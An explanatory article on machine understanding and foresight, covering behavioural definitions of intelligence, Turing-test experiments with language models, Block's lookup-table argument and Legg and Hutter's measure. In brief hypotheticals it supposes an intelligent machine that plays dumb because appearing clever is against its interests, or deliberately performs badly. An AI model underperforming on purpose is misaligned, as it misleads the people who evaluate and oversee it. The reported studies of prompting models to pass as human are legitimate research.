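# Can machines have foresight or understanding? The limits of defining intelligence by behaviour

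## What do "understanding", "foresight" and "behavioural definition" mean?

The debate over machine understanding, in the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence (AI), is about whether a computer that answers like a thinking person also grasps what its answers are about, and whether it can look ahead as people do. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that no machine could arrange words so as to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey, opens with this claim. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now seem to do what Descartes ruled out, and much of the present dispute is about how much that proves.

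Suppose an engineer pastes an inspection report on a steel road bridge into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. The chatbot replies that a bearing, which should let the deck slide as it expands in the heat, has rusted solid. As a result, the deck strains against the girder on every hot day, and a crack at one weld is growing. The chatbot says the girder will probably give way this summer, so the city should close the bridge now. If all of this is correct, everyone can agree that the chatbot gave a true explanation and good advice. To say that it also *understands* why the bridge is failing, or *foresees* the collapse, is to claim something more, but it is hard to say what.

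### Understanding

A system could understand a language, a subject, or why something is so, and it could do well at one of these and badly at another. Understanding a language means knowing what its words and sentences mean and being able to use them. A translator may understand every sentence of the inspection report and have no idea why the bridge is in trouble. Understanding a subject, such as structural engineering, covers a whole field and comes in degrees. Understanding why something is so concerns what explains a single fact, here that this girder is about to fail. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger argues that understanding a subject and understanding why do not reduce to each other, and that neither is simply a form of knowledge.

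People who learn an explanation from someone else can know why something happened without understanding why. If an engineer tells a mayor that a bridge is failing because a bearing has seized, and she believes it, she knows why the bridge is failing. But she may have no idea what a bearing has to do with a crack several metres away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a similar example from Duncan Pritchard: someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will keep asking questions until she sees how it does so. By contrast, when a latecomer says "traffic", the listener understands at once because she already knows how traffic delays people, while the mayor lacks that kind of background knowledge about bridges.

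On the most common account, understanding is a grasp of connections. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote of the understanding that consists in "seeing connections". Jonathan Kvanvig speaks of grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm, 2011) describes the good that the Greeks sought as being able to "grasp" or "see" how the parts of the world are systematically related. Kvanvig's connections hold between pieces of information, while Grimm's hold in the world. This difference matters for a machine that has learned from text. The machine could plausibly pick up connections between statements, since text is full of them. Whether it thereby grasps connections between physical things, such as bearings and girders,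 is a further question about what ties its internal states to those things.

"Grasping" is a metaphor, which Grimm has tried to explain. In later work he compares what a person grasps to a map of variables joined by arrows that show what depends on what. In the bridge example, the state of the bearing and the temperature of the deck both affect the force on the girder, and that force affects the growth of the crack. Grimm calls such maps "mobile". Someone who grasps one properly can imagine changing a value and work out what follows. They can tell that freeing the bearing would slow the crack and that a cool summer would make the girder last longer. Grasping the map also includes knowing which changes make no difference, such as repainting the railings.

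Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, gives the most usable list of what such a grasp lets a person do. She calls it "cognitive control" over a fact and the reason for it. Applied to the bridge, her six abilities look like this:

1. Following someone else's explanation. A second engineer blames a broken drain that pours salty water onto the bearing, and the listener sees how this fits.
2. Explaining the matter in one's own words, for instance to the mayor, without jargon.
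3. Drawing the conclusion from the reason. With only the seized bearing and the crack to go on, one infers that the girder is in danger.
4. Drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason. Railway track that has no room to expand will buckle in a heatwave.
5. Finding the reason from the fact. Told that the girder is cracking, one picks out the bearing and passes over the heavy lorries.
6. Finding the reason in a similar case. Shown a concrete bridge whose supports crack every July, one suspects that its deck cannot move.

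The chatbot's reply is some evidence for the second and fifth abilities, but not for the fourth and sixth, the two that a remembered explanation would not supply. More questions could test for those, so the abilities on Hills's list seem testable in machines. But she also requires that the person believe the fact and its explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have beliefs at all.

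Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that ordinary knowledge needs the same cognitive abilities. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have seen green had it been green, so her knowledge also depends on an ability to track how things might have been. If Sullivan is right, a machine that knows about bridges is closer to understanding them than talk of "grasping" suggests. The argument does not show that a machine with true output is any closer to having knowledge.

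Almost nobody now proposes the feeling of understanding as the test of it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but get it badly wrong when they try to explain it. If the feeling misleads people, a chatbot's claim to understand should count for very little.

### Foresight

A prediction, such as "The bridge will fail this summer", is a statement or expectation about what comes next, produced by any method. A printed tide table predicts high water without looking ahead to anything. Planning requires more than prediction, since a planner chooses a present step because of a later outcome that it represents. A satellite navigation system plans in this thin sense when it picks a left turn now because the turn leads to the destination. Prospection goes further than planning because it means representing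 future situations *as* future, including needs and alternatives that are absent now. Someone engages in prospection when they think in April that ambulances will need another way across the river in August.

Psychologists often use "foresight" more broadly. *A taxonomy of prospection* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2014) defines it as "the ability to represent what might happen in the future" and counts prediction and planning among its forms. The narrower sense is the useful one for discussing machines, because it identifies what could be missing even when a machine forecasts well.

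In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes treated human foresight as no more than expectation drawn from experience. A man who foresees what will become of a criminal recalls what he has seen follow similar crimes before: the officer, the prison, the judge and the gallows. Hobbes held that only the present exists in nature, and that the future is "but a fiction of the mind", which people make by attaching the sequels of past actions to present ones. "The best Prophet naturally is the best guesser", he wrote, and the best guesser is whoever has seen the most. He reserved foresight in the strict sense for God, by whose will things come about. He also thought that the human kind, which he called prudence, does not separate people from animals, since some beasts at a year old pursue their own good more prudently than a child of ten.

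By this standard, a language model would be a strong candidate for foresight, because it has been trained on more records of how things turn out than any person could read. But Hobbes describes two other kinds of thought in the same chapter. One is planning, which starts from a desired end and works back through the means until it reaches something within our power. He says animals do this too. The other is imagining a thing and seeking all the effects it could possibly produce, and he says he has never seen a sign of this except in humans. So even on Hobbes's account, human thought seems to include something that expectation from similar cases does not cover.

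The rival view is that foresight requires thinking about time itself. Hoerl and McCormack (2018), in *Thinking in and about time*, distinguish two systems for dealing with change. A temporal updating system keeps a model of how things are now and revises it as they change. A temporal reasoning system, which they take to come later in both evolution and childhood, can think about other times as other times. An animal with only the first system could learn to avoid a sagging deck, but it could not think of the collapse as an event some months ahead that action today might prevent. Melnikoff and Bargh (2019), in *Problems with the dual-systems approach to temporal cognition*, reply that people have a single system, which becomes capable of representing time. This dispute is about cognitive architecture and does not affect the distinction between reacting to a changing world and representing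 a future one.

Memory research also complicates Hobbes's picture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the hypothesis that people imagine the future by recombining details from remembered episodes into scenes that never happened. It reports that amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, significantly impairs this ability. On this account, Hobbes was right that the materials for foresight come from memory, but wrong, or at least incomplete, about what the mind does with them, since a recombined scene need not repeat the order of any past one.

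Whether a machine can have foresight depends largely on which human mental abilities the definition requires. According to the review *What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?*, many theorists hold that prospection needs episodic memory, the memory of events one has personally lived through. If so, a chatbot without such memory lacks foresight by definition, whatever it says about the future. If the definition requires only that a system represent the future, a chatbot could still qualify. Researchers who test animals and children for foresight have had to choose between the same definitions.

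### Behaviour as definition and behaviour as evidence

A behavioural definition defines a mental property by what a system does or could do, regardless of how it does it. The best-known behavioural criterion for intelligence is Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through text conversation.

Behaviourism, as a view in philosophy, extends this to the mind in general: to understand bridges, or to fear heights, is to behave or be inclined to behave in certain ways. (The psychologists' rule of studying only observable behaviour is a separate choice of method.) The view is attractive because it makes minds publicly checkable. Its standard difficulty is that no mental state leads to behaviour by itself. An engineer who understands why a bridge is failing, but has taken a bribe, will declare it sound. A behaviourist can instead define her understanding as a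 capacity, meaning what she could say under suitable conditions rather than what she is disposed to say. But those conditions seem to include her wanting to tell the truth, and wanting is another mental state that the behaviourist has to define.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. On this view, a state is the belief that the bridge will fail if it has the right causes (such as the inspection readings), combines with other states in the right way (such as a wish that nobody should die), and has the right effects (such as an order to close the road). What the state is made of does not matter, so functionalism allows for machine minds in principle. It is still not a behavioural definition, because the relations between internal states matter too. Two systems could give the same replies while their internal states were related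 quite differently, and a functionalist may say that only one of them believes anything. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, is meant to show that even the right internal program would not be enough for understanding.

One can reject behaviour as a *definition* of understanding and still rely on it as *evidence*. A doctor treats a rash as a sign of measles without thinking that measles is a rash. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, holds a table of real measurements. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance d from the time t with the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one assessment EQUATION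 gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. If scores constitute understanding, LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, but someone who treats scores only as evidence may still judge that EQUATION does, because something inside it captures how distance depends on time.

A defender of behavioural definitions can reasonably reply by asking a new question. If the table has entries for two seconds and three seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for two and a half, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. As Chen and colleagues point out, an account based on abilities can therefore also favour EQUATION, as long as it counts performance on new cases. This reply depends on the table having gaps. It also leaves open how broad an ability a finite number of tests has shown.

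The other family of accounts identifies understanding with something inside the system. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) says that a system understands a property of a thing when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. However, an internal model isn't enough if the system can't use it. Nobody would say a student understood Newton's law of gravitation because a scan found the law encoded in her brain, if she misapplied it in every exercise. These accounts therefore still need behaviour to check whether the internal model affects what the system does.

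### Training and mechanism

One might instead try to settle the bridge case by asking what the chatbot's makers trained it to do. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. If the text continues "the crack in the girder" and the network gave "girder" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If the probability was one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have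 reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. To write, the trained network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The resulting system continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Developers first show it examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scores may be based on human raters' preferences. For the newer "reasoning" models, developers also reward long stretches of written working that end in a correct solution to a mathematics or programming problem.

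Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a chatbot cannot understand bridges because it only predicts the next word. They find two mistakes in it. The argument ignores the later training, which optimises for things other than predicting text, and it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a description of what the system does. LOOK-UP and EQUATION illustrate the second mistake, because training with the goal of giving correct distances would reward either one. Keller and Eisenmann compare this with evolution, whose "goals" of survival and reproduction led to animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

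The comparison shows that a simple goal can produce elaborate means, but it gives no reason to think that this happened in any particular model. Training still matters, since the data and the goal plausibly limit what a network can learn. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models develop forms of understanding, but accept that the same models also memorise passages word for word and rely on shallow correlations. The reply about the bridge might be a lightly altered paragraph from an engineering manual, or it might come from internal states that represent the bearing, the heat and the girder and interact roughly as those things do. Next-token prediction would reward both, so finding out which happened requires either testing the model on new cases that no manual covers or looking inside the network.

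## How has intelligence been defined by behaviour?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". He argued that if these had to follow ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

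In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, but the man can also type "I am the woman", so it helps little when she says it. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. If men fooled interrogators in 40% of games, the machine would have to fool them in about 40% too. In most later versions, a machine and a person each try to convince the judge that they are the human.

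Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. A machine could fulfil this prediction by fooling three interrogators in ten, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, points out that this was not Turing's criterion for passing the test.

Turing's readers disagree about what he thought passing the imitation game would show. If the game defines thinking, a machine thinks if and only if it passes, and no other fact about it could change that. If passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, a machine that fails might still think, but in a way that lets the judge tell it from a human. If passing is only evidence of thinking, what engineers find inside the machine could outweigh it.

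The definitional reading seems the weakest of the three, although it is the one that later behaviourists developed. Turing's talk of replacing the question suggests a definition, but in a 1952 BBC radio discussion he said that he did not want to define thinking. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He replied that this need not worry anyone whose machine plays the game well, which treats passing as sufficient but not necessary. His remark that nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, and that people politely assume it in one another, supports the evidential reading.

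### Language models in the imitation game

Many recent experiments have used a simpler game, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* describes an experiment with over 1.5 million players, who identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a program. This version is easier for the machine because the judge has no person to compare it with.

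Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025, restored the direct comparison between a person and a program. In each game, a judge had up to five minutes to question both on a split screen. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the person being questioned. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

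Before each conversation, Jones and Bergen gave the language model one of two sets of written instructions, called prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they added some background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which looks for key words and fills in stock replies. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA picks out "father" and may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

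The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the program as the human:

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

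A program would score 50% if judges guessed, so a score near 50% could mean either that the program was convincing or that the judges were careless. ELIZA's low score rules out carelessness, at least for the judges overall. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored significantly above 50% in both groups, meaning judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

The figures also show that Turing's forecast was modest. With the minimal prompt, judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 64% of games, within his limit of 70%, although undergraduates could tell it from a person. Among the Prolific workers, even ELIZA came within three percentage points of the limit.

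Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish, where they expected the model to fail. Finnish has far less training text than English, and its spoken form differs markedly from its written form. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, judges with modest skill could have produced the same result, and the test included no weak program like ELIZA to check whether the judges had any skill.

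These experiments show that a language model can pass for a stranger in a typed conversation of five to fifteen minutes with judges who have no special training. They did not test expert judges or speech, which Turing excluded so that tone of voice would not help the judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogues, human judges gave the right answer about 73% of the time.

It is much less clear whether passing the test shows intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In the Finnish study, the researchers had ChatGPT write its own prompt, and the aim it set was to seem like a credible ordinary person, not to seem intelligent.

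Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain a program's success, because it has to seem more human than an actual person in half of its games. The reply has some force, since a program that talked nonsense would lose however much slang it used. But a program can still use a trick to beat a real person if judges are wrong about what distinguishes people from machines. In 23 of the Finnish exchanges, judges cited colloquial language as the sign of a human. They were right twice and wrong fifteen times, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the game tests humanlikeness more directly than intelligence, and that it measures how well a player fits the judge's *idea* of a human.

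### Block's repairs

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, looked for the strongest behavioural definition of intelligence before attacking it. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than others. He started with the crudest version, which defines being intelligent as passing Turing's test when someone administers it. This definition makes the test infallible, so if a machine failed because its teleprinter jammed, it would make no sense to ask whether it was intelligent anyway.

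He first revised the definition so that intelligence was the *disposition* to pass the test. A disposition is what a system would do under certain conditions, as a brittle glass would break if someone dropped it. Under this definition, a system could be intelligent even if a jammed teleprinter made it fail, and passing by luck would not prove that it was intelligent.

The result still depends on the judge. A prejudiced judge might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and a gullible one might accept a mindless program. Weizenbaum's secretary, for instance, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his chatbot, ELIZA, in private. Asking judges whether the machine is *intelligent*, instead of whether it is human, does not help, because the definition would be circular and the judges would keep their prejudices. Block considered it silly to let the nature of thought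 depend on how easily people are fooled.

So Block's second revision of the definition removed the judge and made intelligence the disposition to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks, including remarks that no questioner happens to make. A behaviourist then has to define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, which is harder than it looks because the sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense" is nonsense. Block doubted that anyone could do this, but granted it for the sake of argument.

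This version has no judge, but it still has to face three standard objections to behaviourism, which concern the link between a mind and its behaviour:

- **Beliefs and desires work together.** Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised the difficulty that the bribed engineer illustrates: what a mental state leads someone to do depends on their other mental states.
- **A perfect actor can break the link.** Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and others who show every sign of pain and feel none.
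- **A paralysed person can be in pain** without being disposed to wince or cry out.

Applied to intelligence, all three show that the disposition to reply sensibly isn't necessary. An intelligent machine might believe that looking clever is against its interests, play dumb perfectly, or have no working output. But they don't show that the disposition is insufficient. Someone who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever anyone said to it.

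Block's third repair replaced the disposition with a capacity, which deals with all three objections. The paralysed thinker could reply sensibly if her body worked, and the actor who plays dumb and the machine that sees no advantage in looking clever could do so if they chose to. The prompts in Jones and Bergen's experiments give a rough modern parallel. GPT-4.5 usually failed to pass for human with the minimal prompt, but it had the capacity to pass and did so when given the persona prompt.

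Formally, a disposition is a list of statements of the form "if input *i* arrives, output *o* follows". A capacity adds a condition about the system's state: "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* arrives, output *o* follows". For people, *s* would include suitable beliefs and desires. Block suggested that the behaviourist could avoid leaving these mental terms undefined by describing the states in physiological or functional terms, much as one might specify that a machine's fuses are intact. He knew that some readers would think this gave too large a role to the system's internal states, but he was happy to allow it because he believed that even this version failed. His counterexample was an imagined lookup-table machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation of a given length.

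### Legg and Hutter's measure

Block's definition covers only conversation and treats intelligence as all or nothing. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to any agent and allow for degrees. They took ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and summed up what they shared: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

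To turn this into mathematics, they have an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so an environment can pose almost any task by rewarding success at it. The total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

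Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of intelligence. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

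A simple example with two environments shows how the sum works. Both have a left and a right button, with a lamp above each, and one lamp lights at random on every turn. In the first environment, pressing left always earns the reward. In the second, the agent has to press the button under the lit lamp. Suppose the shortest descriptions of the environments take 2 and 3 bits (real ones would be far longer), so the weights are 1/4 and 1/8. One agent always presses left, so its expected rewards are 1 and 0.5. Another agent experiments until it finds the rule, losing a little reward in each environment, and its expected reward is 0.9 in both.

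- Always left: (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 0.5) = 0.3125
- Learner: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.9) = 0.3375

The learner scores higher. But if the second environment took 5 bits to describe, its weight would be 1/32, and the agent that always presses left would score about 0.266 while the learner would score about 0.253. The ranking depends on the description lengths, which depend partly on the programming language used for the descriptions.

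Summing over many environments also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who gives a player $10 each time the player says "Yes", but will shoot the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. An unintelligent player who happens to say "No" in that round survives. But the same answer would miss out on money in simpler environments where "Yes" keeps earning it, and the sum gives those environments more weight.

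The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A usable test is also hard to build because a computer can only approach the exact score in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

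Legg and Hutter's measure does not need a judge, but it scores what an agent would do rather than what it could do. An intelligent agent that deliberately played badly would therefore get a low score, which is the same objection as in the perfect actor example. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but they think such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

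No term in the formula refers to what happens inside the agent. The symbol π stands only for a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a human pressing keys. If a human and a program would choose the same actions with the same probabilities, they get the same score.

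## Could a machine that only looks up its answers pass every test?

Block's counterexample starts from the fact that the number of different typed conversations that would fit into an hour is finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of characters and a person can press only so many keys in that time. The number is enormous, but a team with unlimited time and storage could in principle write down every one of these conversations.

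Block imagines programmers who do this with the help of a very large grant. They keep only the conversations in which the party that the machine will play always replies sensibly. To give it a consistent personality, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype. The machine then needs only a simple search routine:

1. The questioner types a sentence, A.
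2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
3. The questioner types C. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence.
4. The two carry on like this until the hour is up.

A more compact version stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each remark the questioner could make next, and so on. The machine follows the branch that matches what the questioner types.

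If the programmers modelled a bridge engineer instead of Aunt Bertha, the machine could explain why the girder was cracking and, if asked, what difference a cool summer would make. In conversation it would seem to have all six abilities on Hills's list. Unlike LOOK-UP, the earlier table of falling distances, Block's table has no gaps for conversations of up to an hour.

The lookup-table machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a questioner could type, which is all that Block's repaired definition requires for intelligence. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the list.

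A behaviourist might answer that the machine only passes on other people's replies, as a two-way radio does, and so has no capacity of its own. Block replies that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question before answering it, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Only the machine responds to the questioner, so the capacity to respond belongs to the machine.

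Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. In 1956 they pointed out that a machine with a dictionary of responses to all possible inputs would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense. Block turned their remark into an argument against every behavioural definition of intelligence.

### What follows from the argument

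The argument has two premises, that the lookup-table machine is possible and that it isn't intelligent. If both are true, being able to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. Block calls this last claim psychologism.

He thinks the argument extends beyond conversation. Suppose that Martians had eyes like film cameras, which sent the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. But there are only finitely many such pictures, so only finitely many sequences of them could occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence with a suitable movement for each, and build a robot that acted sensibly in every situation by looking up its next movement. A lookup table could also score well on Legg and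 Hutter's measure, which also depends only on actions, if the table could be infinitely long.

Psychologism allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as humans do. In another of Block's examples, people get to know a different group of Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films. Psychologists then find that Martian minds work differently from human ones. Perhaps humans draw inferences directly from English sentences, while Martians first translate the sentences into a logical code. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour as intelligent, but leaves open how many other ways would count.

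This also means that we learn little from the argument about what intelligence is. Block suggests that the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits that he cannot say much more. He doesn't think he needs to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

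### Is the table really mindless?

The second premise rests on intuition, and some critics have questioned it. One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who discovered this would stop treating the games as evidence that Jones was a genius, without changing the meaning of any word, because the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

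Block can credit the lookup machine's replies to its programmers without doing the same for every computer program. A machine that could learn and solve problems would produce answers that its makers had never thought of. In his view, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents had a lot to do with it.

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but rejects Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone with romantic lines that a friend whispers to him. The man is reciting, and we can say so without any theory of what goes on in his head. If this is right, a behaviourist can deny on behavioural grounds that the machine is intelligent.

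The comparison works well as long as somebody wrote the lines. However, Block considers a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Nobody would have given this machine its lines, so it would not be reciting in the ordinary sense. And if "behaviour" includes where the words came from, it covers more than the actual and potential responses in the previous section's behavioural definitions.

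*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) challenges the premise. McDermott first argues that the table must not come from a team of writers. If one actor answered the judge's questions while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, everyone would agree that the judge was talking to the actor. If a crowd of actors prepared replies to every possible next question, the judge would still be talking to actors, with a short delay. McDermott thinks preparing replies further ahead would never change this, so the answers in a table written by people would be evidence only about those people.

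McDermott then offers another way to make the table. He supposes that cognitive science succeeds and someone writes a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, except perhaps her conscious experience. A computer that runs for a limited time can pass through only a finite number of states, and a program this complex would almost certainly never repeat one. Its possible histories would therefore form a tree with the same shape as Block's. An automatic procedure could rewrite the program as that tree, much as software engineers "optimise" a program by storing results to save time. If the original program had beliefs and intelligence, he argues, we should accept that the optimised version has them too. It would have a shorter lifespan, but we could not simply assume that it was mindless.

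This makes Block's intuition look less secure than the toaster remark suggests. People tend to picture the small search routine, which does almost nothing, and forget the vast structure it searches. But the argument depends on what optimisation can remove from a program while leaving it intelligent. A printed table of logarithms gives the results of calculations without calculating anything, and if thinking is a process, a table of its results may likewise not think.

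Even if McDermott is right, his argument does not support defining intelligence by behaviour. He credits the table with intelligence because its states correspond to those of a program that models a mind, which is a fact about the table's internal organisation. His argument would not apply to a table that came about by accident and matched no such program, even if that table gave the same replies.

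### How big would the table be?

Block takes his first figure from the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, admittedly without evidence, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The tree is smaller because only the questioner's 50 remarks branch, and each has a single reply. It still has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ paths, while Shieber estimates that the accessible universe could hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. McDermott allows longer remarks, of up to 500 characters, and estimates that the questioner can choose from about 10³⁶⁷ at each turn. Over 50 exchanges, that gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ paths (he prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which makes no practical difference).

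A language model is tiny by this standard. A model with a trillion parameters (weights), each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. A table of that size could store a one-bit answer, such as yes or no, to fewer than 2% of Block's 10¹⁵ possible *opening* sentences, with no room left for the rest of the conversation.

One could save space by grouping similar remarks and storing one reply for each group. But the machine would then have to recognise which remarks were similar in the ways that mattered. "The bearing has seized" and "the bearing hasn't seized" differ by only one word but need different replies. Sorting remarks like this is part of what we normally mean by following a conversation, so the more a table relies on it, the less it resembles Block's machine.

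Block replies that size is irrelevant. A definition says what intelligence is, so it has to hold in every logically possible case, including those that the laws of physics rule out, and a single exception refutes it. He adds that the machine might be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the whole table might fit into a space the size of a human head, with creatures the size of electrons doing the recording.

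Abolishing the time limit doesn't help the behaviourist much. Any finite table will eventually run out of replies, but so will any person, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The behaviourist could say that a person *would* be able to continue if they had unlimited memory and never died or got bored. Block points out that this means imagining improvements to some of a person's mental mechanisms, which a purely behavioural definition isn't supposed to mention.

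The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different repair, a limit on resources. On this version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. The lookup-table machine fails this condition because doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of paths in the tree, from 10⁷⁵⁰ with 50 remarks from the questioner to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ with 100.

Block first responds that this concedes his point, because the definition now mentions how the system produces its replies. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough, some variant of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also become exponentially harder as problems get longer.

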